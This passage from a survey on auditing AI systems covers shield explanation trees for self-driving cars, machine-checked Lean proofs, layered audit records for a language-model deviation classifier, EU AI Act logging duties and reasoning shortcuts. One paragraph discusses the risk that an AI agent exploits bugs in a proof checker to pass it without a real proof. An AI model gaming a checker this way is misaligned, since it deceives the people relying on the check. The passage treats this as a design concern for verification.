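- Level 1 explains how risky the state is. It is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away.
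- Level 2 explains which actions the shield allows. Only braking is safe, because the object is less than 5 metres away.
- Level 3 explains what a blocked action would lead to. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and even braking from there would end in a collision within two more steps.

Level 3 works much like a certificate. The program collects the most probable sequences of events that start with the blocked action and end in a violation, until their combined probability reaches the threshold. In another task, an agent crosses a frozen lake and may slip into a hole. The sequences for one forbidden move north had a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. A reader with the model can check the sum. However, the sequences assume that the agent takes the safest action after the forbidden one, and the tree doesn't prove that those later actions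 are the safest, so the reader still has to rely on the shield's calculation for that.

Rieder and colleagues compared the sizes of the trees and the shields on four versions of the highway task:

| Highway task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in Level 1 | Average nodes in Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
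| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a single tree. In the largest task, that tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels makes it roughly five times smaller again. In the two fixed-speed tasks, splitting the tree does not make it smaller. Some trees are also larger than the averages suggest. With two lanes and variable speed, one Level 2 tree had 81 nodes while the others were small.

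The Level 1 tree classifies every state as the shield does, so it is an exact explanation of the shield's categories. It is small partly because the researchers supplied useful quantities, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. They report that one more such quantity would drastically shrink the largest trees, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task.

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study to future work. Nobody has tested whether drivers or auditors understand these trees, or whether the trees help them notice a badly designed shield, though 57 nodes are probably easier for people to handle than 232,216 table entries. Computing a Level 2 tree took more than a second on a laptop in most of the highway tasks, which is fast enough for an investigator but too slow to give a passenger an explanation before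 the car brakes.

Even a clear shield explains only what it forbids. In a safe state it permits every action, so it cannot explain why the car chose a particular lane. If someone complained about behaviour outside the specification, such as a car always taking longer routes through one neighbourhood, an auditor would find that the car had passed every check, but the checks would not explain its choice of route.

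### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians are having a similar argument about proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He made it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and has no accompanying paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages.

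A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The volunteers relied on four tests. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. None of the tests required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true, and the communities look forward to others explaining the new ideas.

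The tests came from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard about how to judge AI-written Lean code. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a valid Lean proof does not necessarily show that the written argument an AI system translated into Lean is correct.

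The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the Lean kernel accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. A separate bug let it pass a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

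In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers, and says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof got through only because of two different bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura has the better argument on this case, but the case also shows that a second checker is of limited use if nobody updates it.

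Lean's developers have since proved things about the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover bugs in the compiler or other software that runs con-leche. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. The volunteers used both checkers on the Riemann proof.

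Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, gives a reason for this effort that also applies to shields. Powerful AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to. Still, training that rewards a system for passing a check also rewards it for exploiting a bug in the check, so a checker for a learned system needs to be more reliable than one that only has to catch honest mistakes.

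Two months before the Riemann proof, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could harm the field. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that an argument must be intelligible and give people insight to count as a proof.

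Other mathematicians disagree about how much understanding matters. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from people who want understanding mainly to solve problems to people who solve problems mainly to understand. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), replies that standards for understanding and even for valid proof have always changed. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb.

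The dispute also concerns responsibility. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is true of any check a person does not carry out personally, but the authority in this case is unusually open to challenge because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers.

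The medallists' argument is weaker for audits than for mathematics, because understanding is much of what mathematicians want from a proof, while a passenger mainly wants to arrive safely. The argument is stronger when a company has to repair a system or a regulator has to decide whether a rule is any good, because a list of passed checks is not enough for either task.

### What a passed check assumes

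Checking works unusually well in mathematics because a theorem can be written in symbols without interpreting sensor data. A shield can only check the state it receives. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires the user to write a function that turns each observation into a state of the environment model. If that function rounds distances to the nearest 3 metres, it records an obstacle 4.6 metres away as being 6 metres away. In Rieder and colleagues' example, the shield would then let the car keep its speed when it should brake.

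Observations can also arrive late. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, so a shield that treats the last camera frame as current will overestimate the distance to whatever is ahead. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests shields in simulated cars.

A misperceived pedestrian is harder for a shield to handle. Suppose again that a person is standing in the road and the network outputs 0.1 for "pedestrian". Driving on carries a collision risk of 0.9 if someone is there and none otherwise. If the shield receives only the label "no pedestrian", it computes a risk of 0 and lets the car continue. If it receives the score, it computes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and blocks the action at ε = 0.01. Using the score is safer here, but the shield would then block the action whenever the score was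 above about 0.011, so the car might stop constantly. This design also works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Marra and colleagues note that accounting for uncertainty may require probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder.

The probabilities in the environment model matter just as much. In the parked-van example, the shield blocked the car from keeping its speed because pedestrians stepped out 10% of the time. If the developers had entered 1%, the computed risk would have been 0.005, and the shield would have allowed an action whose real risk was 0.05. The calculation would still have been correct, and a certificate for it would have passed.

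Developers can avoid estimating such probabilities by planning for the worst case. Pranger and Könighofer's software lets developers model the environment as an opponent that always makes the most harmful move. The pedestrian then always steps out, and the risk of keeping speed becomes 0.5. The guarantee no longer depends on how often pedestrians appear, but it still depends on the list of moves available to them. The car will also slow down for every parked van.

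An auditor can test the 1% estimate by counting how often pedestrians stepped out in front of the company's cars. To do this, the auditor needs a log of the camera frames, the states the shield received, the risks it computed and the version of the model it used, not just the word "pass".

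## The view that an audit needs a layered record

Rombach and colleagues argued in June 2026 that an audit record should separate the different kinds of evidence and mark how far each can be trusted. A camera frame, a computed risk and a model version come from different parts of a system, and an auditor cannot rely on them all equally. Their proposal is meant for regulated industries, where an inspector may examine a decision long after the system made it.

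Their proposal provides a separate record for each of the three audit questions. A process model formally describes a workflow's steps and their permitted order, and its state shows why a step ran. The language model's rationale and its sources give the evidence. A validation log shows whether the formal constraints held. Annotations distinguish what the system's structure guarantees from best-effort accounts of a neural computation.

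This view is compatible with most techniques that the other views favour. One record could hold a derivation, an abductive explanation and a shield's log, as long as nobody presents them as equally reliable.

### A contaminated delivery

The proposal's main example comes from drug manufacturing. When a raw material is contaminated, a test fails, or something else departs from requirements, the company opens a "deviation". Staff record it, classify its severity, contain the problem, look for the root cause, propose corrective actions, obtain approval, check that the actions worked, and close the case. The person who investigates a deviation is not allowed to approve the corrective actions.

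Companies have run such workflows in software for decades. Rombach and colleagues explain that the older software assigned each step either to a trusted person or to a script whose output was easy to verify. A language model fits neither description, because it can return a correctly formatted answer that is wrong.

In their example, the process reaches a step named CLASSIFY_SEVERITY. A "mediation layer" between the process model and the language model builds a prompt from the description of the deviation, excerpts from the company's operating procedures, and the severity of earlier cases. The language model must answer MINOR, MAJOR or CRITICAL, and CRITICAL triggers a mandatory notification to the regulator. If the answer meets these requirements, the layer accepts it and the process moves on. Otherwise, the layer prompts the model again and identifies the violated constraint.

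Suppose an inspection finds particles in a delivery and the model outputs MAJOR. The hypothetical record below uses three labels. "Guaranteed" marks what the workflow software controlled, "checked" marks a formal test that the software ran, and "best effort" marks unverified content from a neural model.

| Audit question | Field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this step? | Step | CLASSIFY_SEVERITY | Guaranteed |
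| Why this step? | Reason it was open | Deviation recorded, severity still missing | Guaranteed |
| Why this step? | Process model | Version 7 | Guaranteed |
| What evidence? | Material in the prompt | Inspection report, procedure 12, severity of 40 earlier cases | Guaranteed |
| What evidence? | Status of procedure 12 | In force on that day | Checked |
| What evidence? | Quoted passage | "Particles on outer bag", page 2 | Checked |
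| What evidence? | Rationale | The contamination did not reach the material | Best effort |
| Did the constraints hold? | Severity | MAJOR | Best effort |
| Did the constraints hold? | Permitted label | Pass | Checked |
| Did the constraints hold? | Notification rule | Pass, no notification required | Checked |
| Did the constraints hold? | Next step | Containment | Guaranteed |

Each label covers a narrow claim. The record guarantees that the model received the inspection report, but not that the report influenced its answer. The quotation check confirms that the words are on page 2, but the model may have chosen MAJOR for some other reason. The label "guaranteed" itself holds only if the workflow software worked correctly and nobody altered the log.

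The 40 earlier cases come from what Rombach and colleagues call a Case Graph, a database that links deviations to batches, suppliers and corrective actions. Neural models extract much of the graph's content from written reports, so the software can guarantee which entries it put in the prompt but not that those entries are accurate. Rombach and colleagues want the graph to show which document each entry came from, whether the procedures it refers to are still current, and which agents may change it.

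### How a wrong label passes every check

Now suppose that page 3 of the inspection report contains a laboratory result showing that particles had reached the material, and that the correct label was CRITICAL. The mediation layer applies two constraints:

```
severity is MINOR, MAJOR or CRITICAL
if severity is CRITICAL, the company notifies the regulator
```

The label MAJOR satisfies the first constraint. It also satisfies the second, because an if-then rule can be broken only when its "if" part is true, and the wrong label makes that part false. The rule meant for serious cases therefore doesn't apply. Since no constraint failed, the layer doesn't prompt the model again. The regulator never hears about the contamination, even though every entry marked "guaranteed" or "checked" is accurate.

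Formal checks would have caught other mistakes. The answer "SEVERE" would have failed the first constraint, and trying to continue after CRITICAL without a notification would have failed the second.

Human approval may not catch the error either. Rombach and colleagues say that a person must confirm a classification that triggers mandatory reporting. A person would then review a false CRITICAL classification, which takes some of the company's time, but might never see a false MAJOR one, because it triggers no report.

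The trust labels help an auditor who opens this record. The outcome depends on two entries labeled "best effort", the severity and the rationale, and the auditor could check both against a short inspection report in a few minutes. The labels are less helpful to an auditor who must choose which of thousands of records to open, because the severity is labeled "best effort" in every one.

The error can also spread. If the system stores this case as MAJOR in the Case Graph, later prompts will include it as a precedent. Rombach and colleagues note that agents query the same graph their outputs help build, though they present this mainly as an opportunity for learning. An auditor would want the record to show which precedents a person had confirmed.

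A stronger constraint, such as a rule requiring CRITICAL whenever the laboratory finds particles inside the material, could have caught the mistake. The rule would work only if the system received the laboratory result as structured data and not as a sentence on page 3. Many useful conditions are harder to formalize. Rombach and colleagues give the example "the CAPA addresses the root cause" (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive actions), which takes judgment to assess. Simple type checks are easy to verify but catch little, and Rombach and colleagues describe this trade-off as unsolved.

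### Compliance by construction

In many systems built on language models, developers describe the workflow in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Rombach and colleagues would have the process model determine which steps are available at each point, and use the language model only to carry them out. The language model then cannot skip an approval or another mandatory step, or take steps in the wrong order, because those options are never available. They call this "compliance-by-construction". The system would still need guardrails, which separately monitor the language model's outputs, to catch a misjudged severity or a poorly reasoned corrective action.

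Their main argument for the design is that a monitor may detect a violation only after it has happened, which in a regulated process is already a regulatory finding. This holds for such monitors, but a shield also blocks actions in advance. Compliance-by-construction is close to a pre-shield and has the same drawback for audits, because the log doesn't show whether the language model would have skipped the approval if it could.

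Rombach and colleagues also write that the process enters only states that the process model prescribes, never one that the language model chose. This claim needs qualifying because the process model prescribes two branches, one with a notification and one without, and the language model's label determines which one a case follows. The design guarantees the order of steps within each branch, but a wrong label can still send a case down the wrong branch.

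### Sending uncertain cases to a person

For errors of judgment, Rombach and colleagues propose to measure the language model's uncertainty and let the symbolic layer act on it. A highly uncertain case would go to a person even if the step normally ran without one. Among the methods they recommend is conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. For severity labels, a standard version works like this:

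1. Developers collect past deviations that experts have classified and that played no part in training the model.
2. For each deviation, they take the probability that the model gave to the expert's label and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model found the right label unlikely.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
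4. For a new deviation, the system keeps every label whose score, again 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives MINOR 0.05, MAJOR 0.60 and CRITICAL 0.35 for the contaminated delivery, the set contains MAJOR and CRITICAL, so the case goes to a person, who may well read page 3. If the probabilities were 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, the set would contain only MAJOR and the process would continue.

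The method guarantees that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, however the model works internally, as long as new cases come from the same mix as the past ones. A new supplier or a changed production line can break that condition, and a new version of the language model requires fresh calibration. Rombach and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots used this method and asked for human help whenever the set held more than one option.

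An auditor could easily misread the 90% figure, which is an average over all deviations. If only 5% of deviations are CRITICAL, the sets could omit the right label in every CRITICAL case and still include it 95% of the time overall. Developers can calibrate on CRITICAL cases separately, but by the formula in step 3, they then need at least 9 such cases for a 10% miss rate and 99 for a 1% miss rate, and a factory may not have had 99 critical deviations.

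The figure also doesn't measure the error rate in the cases the system handles alone. Out of 1,000 deviations, the sets may omit the right label in about 100. If 600 deviations produce a single label, all 100 errors could be among them, which would make about 17% of the unreviewed decisions wrong.

Rules in the symbolic layer can make the method safer. They could send a case to a person whenever the set includes CRITICAL, and let a case with a set of MINOR and MAJOR continue if both labels lead to the same next step. A confident mistake would still be accepted, such as a contaminated delivery for which the model gave CRITICAL only 0.08. The company would need experts to review a random sample of the accepted cases to find out how often this happens.

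The set of possible labels also belongs in the audit record, but none of the three trust labels fits it well. The set comes with a guarantee about how often such sets miss the correct label in the long run. This is stronger than "best effort" but doesn't confirm that this particular deviation was MAJOR. A useful entry would give the miss rate and the calibration date.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole design works. Rombach and colleagues describe their paper as a research agenda that identifies problems rather than solutions, and say nobody has yet demonstrated that compliance-by-construction is feasible. They report no comparison with guardrails alone and no test of whether auditors find more errors with labelled records. The approach also requires a company to maintain formal process models, as drug manufacturers do but many organizations don't, and the extra complexity may not be worthwhile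 for low-risk work. The severity example is still a good argument for the labels, since without them a reader could easily take a column of accurate passes as evidence that the classification was right.

### When the EU's high-risk duties apply

Rombach and colleagues add that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect on 2 August 2026, and that architectures with formal guarantees are becoming legally necessary.

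The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, has since postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act) now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products (covered by Annex I) have until 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore install a system in 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, never come under the logging duty.

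It is also unclear whether the severity classifier would count as high-risk under the Act. Under the product route, an AI component is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product that requires third-party assessment. According to the amending regulation, software does not serve a safety function if its only purpose is automation or quality control unrelated to safety. A tool that sorts deviations in a drug factory may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's articles on logging and transparency also don't require formal guarantees, so "legally necessary" is too strong.

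### Who receives which record

The duties to log and explain serve different readers, and one document would not suit them all:

| Duty | Who provides the information | Who receives it | Applies from | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system, through logs that its provider designs | The provider and the deployer, for monitoring | December 2027 or August 2028 | Process trace and validation log, with inputs and versions |
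| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | Guide to the logs and trust labels, with measured error rates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person | August 2026, with the doubt discussed below | Short account of the AI system's role and the main reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organization controlling the data | The person the data describe | Already applies | The data used, and the changes that would have altered the result |
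| GDPR, disputed secrets | The organization controlling the data | The supervisory authority or court | Already applies | The full record |

The AI Act's *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires automatic logs over a system's lifetime that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the people who verified a result. It does not require logs to contain reasons, so for most systems a log could comply without any rationale from the language model. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, says deployers, the organizations that use a system, must keep logs for at least six months. An investigator examining old precedents would need them for longer.

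*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Either way, it is good practice to record how people and the system interact. If the contaminated delivery goes to a reviewer, for example, the record should show what the reviewer saw and whether they opened the inspection report before confirming MAJOR.

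Rombach and colleagues say that layered records would directly address Article 13. But the European Commission's consolidated text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, mainly requires providers to design systems whose output deployers can interpret, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and the handling of logs. A record of one decision would not meet those requirements. Instructions telling the drug company that severity is a best-effort entry, and how often that entry has been wrong in tests, would come much closer.

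Article 86 concerns people, so a loan refusal is a better example than a contaminated delivery. Suppose a bank employee refuses someone a loan after seeing an AI system's credit score. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank has to provide them, even if another company built the system. A process trace would help establish whether the employee could overrule the score, and whether they ever did.

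BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for the right to explanation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should enable people to recognize a violation of their rights. It should include the system's purpose and the specific data used. Article 86 mentions neither, so courts may require a narrower explanation.

The July amendments did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a bank could therefore argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

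The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides such a right for decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score she received indicated very good credit.

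An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, and left that judgment to the Vienna court.

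The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, and the demand for brevity rules out giving the customer a complete derivation. A statement of how different data would have changed the decision can meet both requirements. If a lender tells an applicant that two more years at the same address would have led to approval, an auditor can change that one value, run the system again and see whether it approves the application. In a layered record, such a statement could carry the label "checked", while a language model's account of its reasons would remain "best effort".

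If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The full layered record is most useful when the authority or court reviews the disputed information. With the inputs, the model version and the score that the phone operator received, it could work out why that score led to a refusal when the score sent to CK indicated very good credit. It could not if the company had kept only the explanation it wrote for her afterwards.

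## Whether the learned symbols mean what they are called

Derivations, abductive explanations and shield logs all refer to symbols by name, so their value to an auditor depends on whether the network's learned symbols match what people mean by those names. Training on correct actions alone often does not ensure that they match.

### How many meanings fit the same decisions

A trained network maps the true symbols, meaning what is really in the scene, to the symbols it predicts. Under the intended mapping, the two always match. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping that makes every training decision correct. If m is the mapping and g is a combination of true symbols, a shortcut meets two conditions:

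```
rule(m(g)) = rule(g)    for every g in the training data
m(g) ≠ g                for at least one g
```

The car's two yes-or-no symbols have four combinations, and the rule is to stop if either symbol is true. Suppose the training data include all four:

| What is in the scene | Correct action | Predictions that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drive on | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
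| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

The number of mappings that fit is 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give a general formula in which M combinations that lead to the same decision multiply the count by M to the power of M. With a third hazard in the rule, seven combinations would require a stop, and 7⁷, or 823,543, mappings would fit.

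Suppose that each predicted symbol can depend only on its own true symbol, perhaps because one network's input shows only the traffic light and another's shows only the road. When neither hazard is present, both networks must output "no". When only a pedestrian is present, the red-light network gets the same input as before and again outputs "no", so the other network must output "pedestrian". By the same argument, the red-light network must report a red light when that is the only hazard, so only the intended mapping remains.

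This result depends on the training data as well as the design. If pedestrians appear in the footage only when the light is red, a second mapping also fits, in which the network never detects pedestrians. Without the restriction on what each symbol can depend on, the same footage would allow 36 mappings.

Auditors can't detect a shortcut from low decision error, because all 27 mappings produce the same decision for every image. The mappings also have the same training loss and the same accuracy on new images of the same kind, so collecting more such images doesn't help. According to Marconato and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved that when several combinations share a decision, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero decision loss while its symbol loss grows without limit. If the car's network gives the true combination a probability of 0.001, its symbol loss is −ln 0.001, or about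 6.9. If the probability is one in a million, the symbol loss is about 13.8. The decision loss can be zero in both cases.

### When the rules change

A shortcut becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols under another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Suppose its developers take the network from the car, and that network outputs "red light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights. With a person in the road, the ambulance's log might read:

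```
emergency      true
red light      0.98
pedestrian     0.02
constraint     no driving on while a pedestrian is ahead: pass
action         drive on
```

The derivation is valid, and the constraint check passes because it compares "drive on" with a false value for "pedestrian". A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would have the same flaw, because it would cover only what the network labels "pedestrian". Comparing the log with the camera frame reveals the mistake.

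### What trained networks learn

The count covers only the possible mappings. To find out which ones networks learn, researchers have to label the symbols in a test set and score them separately from the decisions. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a set of tasks called rsbench for this purpose. They trained five kinds of model on three of the tasks, ten times each with different random seeds.

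The table gives results for two neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (which use fuzzy logic), and for a concept bottleneck model that received labels for some symbols. Each cell contains the F1 score for decisions, followed by the F1 score for symbols. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Concept bottleneck model |
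|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two even or two odd handwritten digits | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Recognizing patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.59 |
| Choosing actions in synthetic driving scenes | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.61 |

On addition, DeepProbLog usually got the sum right, but its score for the digits was below the roughly 0.10 expected from random guessing, and it used only about half of the ten digits. Marconato and colleagues use a smaller example to show how this can happen. If the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data would rule out every misreading, provided the network reads each digit separately.

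Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the driving models under the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog's decision score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72. This fits the prediction that poor symbols transfer badly, but the system with the slightly lower symbol score lost less, so symbol quality is probably not the only cause. The researchers chose tasks that provably allow shortcuts. Their results are good evidence that standard training doesn't avoid shortcuts on such tasks, but they don't measure how common shortcuts are in deployed systems.

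Results from another set of arithmetic tasks are much less alarming. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on rsbench's arithmetic with ten seeds per task and examined 40,000 predictions. The models reached the right answer from wrong symbols in only 94 of them. All 94 occurred where the rule multiplied by zero, which hides a misreading of the other digit because 0 × 7 and 0 × 1 are both 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Twelve other answers could also have been reached from wrong symbols, but no model did so.

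Some of the 94 cases were probably ordinary misreadings that happened not to change the decision. Xu calculated from each model's usual rate of confusing digits that independent errors would produce about 6.2 such cases per seed, compared with the 9.4 observed. In a different experiment, twenty models learned a rule about the colours and shapes of objects, and they made 20,223 symbol errors that left the decision correct. Shortcuts are evidently much more frequent in some tasks than in others, so an auditor cannot assume that a possible shortcut did or did not occur.

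### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

The developers of a concept bottleneck model address this problem directly by labeling the concepts in training images and training a network to predict them. They then train a second part, often a weighted sum, to make decisions from those predictions. In Bortolotti and colleagues' driving task, the model received symbol labels for about 700 examples, covering nine important symbols such as "red light" and "person". It had the best symbol score in the comparison, 0.61, but the worst decision score, 0.60. The researchers attribute the low decision score to the weighted sum, which is too simple for the driving rules.

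Because the second part learns its own rule, it can learn a wrong rule that compensates for wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They note that labels can make the concepts accurate without making the learned rule correct, so an auditor has to check both.

Accurate concepts can also leak information, which means that small differences in a concept's score, a number between 0 and 1, carry facts that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose a car's bottleneck contains only "pedestrian", but the car is also trained to stop for fallen trees. The network might learn to output 0.95 for a pedestrian, 0.05 for an empty road and 0.30 for a tree, and the second part might learn to stop above 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, "pedestrian" is correct in every image. But when the car stops for a tree, the score in its log is "pedestrian 0.30", which looks like caution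 about a possible person. If an investigator corrected the score to 0, the car would no longer stop for the tree.

Fixed rules make leakage harder but do not prevent it. If the car in the running example stops when the probability of a pedestrian or a red light exceeds 0.5, the network can give a tree scores of 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "red light". Each score counts as "no", but the combined probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the car stops.

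A developer can test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and rerunning the decisions. In both examples, the car would no longer stop for trees. Rounding the scores permanently would stop the leakage, but it would also discard real uncertainty about whether a person is in the road, which a shield may need.

Labels are expensive, so some developers get the concepts from a pretrained vision-language model instead. Marra and colleagues warn that the resulting system may inherit that model's mistakes about what the concepts mean.

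### Remedies and their costs

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* traced shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. Each remedy changes at least one of these, or else warns people about the ambiguity that remains. For the car, the effects are easy to count:

| Remedy | Mappings left out of 27 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label both symbols in every combination | 1 | People must label many images |
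| Label "pedestrian" only | 4 | About half as many labels |
| Also train on the ambulance rule | 4 | Correct actions for a second task |
| Separate networks, each tied to its own symbol | 1 | A reliable way to isolate each object |
| Measure uncertainty about symbols | 27, with a warning | Several networks, or a more complex one |

Labels are the most dependable remedy, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. In the worst case, developers would have to label every combination, and 20 yes-or-no symbols have more than a million. According to Marconato and colleagues, symbol labels prevented all shortcuts in experiments on arithmetic and simple visual scenes but not on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images. A version that needs fewer labels uses a few labelled examples of each symbol as prototypes and classifies new images by their similarity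 to them. This works only if the network represents images of the same symbol similarly.

Training on several tasks at once rules out mappings that work for one task but not another. Under the ambulance rule, the vehicle must drive on if there is only a red light but stop if there is a pedestrian, so the network can no longer confuse red lights with pedestrians. It can still get the light wrong when a pedestrian is present, because neither rule depends on the light in that case. Four mappings therefore remain, all of which identify pedestrians correctly.

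Choosing a useful second task takes care. For the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, Marconato and colleagues point out that also asking which number is larger leaves a shortcut. They recommend asking for the product instead and say that only the intended reading then fits, but a network could still swap 4 and 5 without changing the sum or the product. Asking for both the product and the larger number would determine all four digits.

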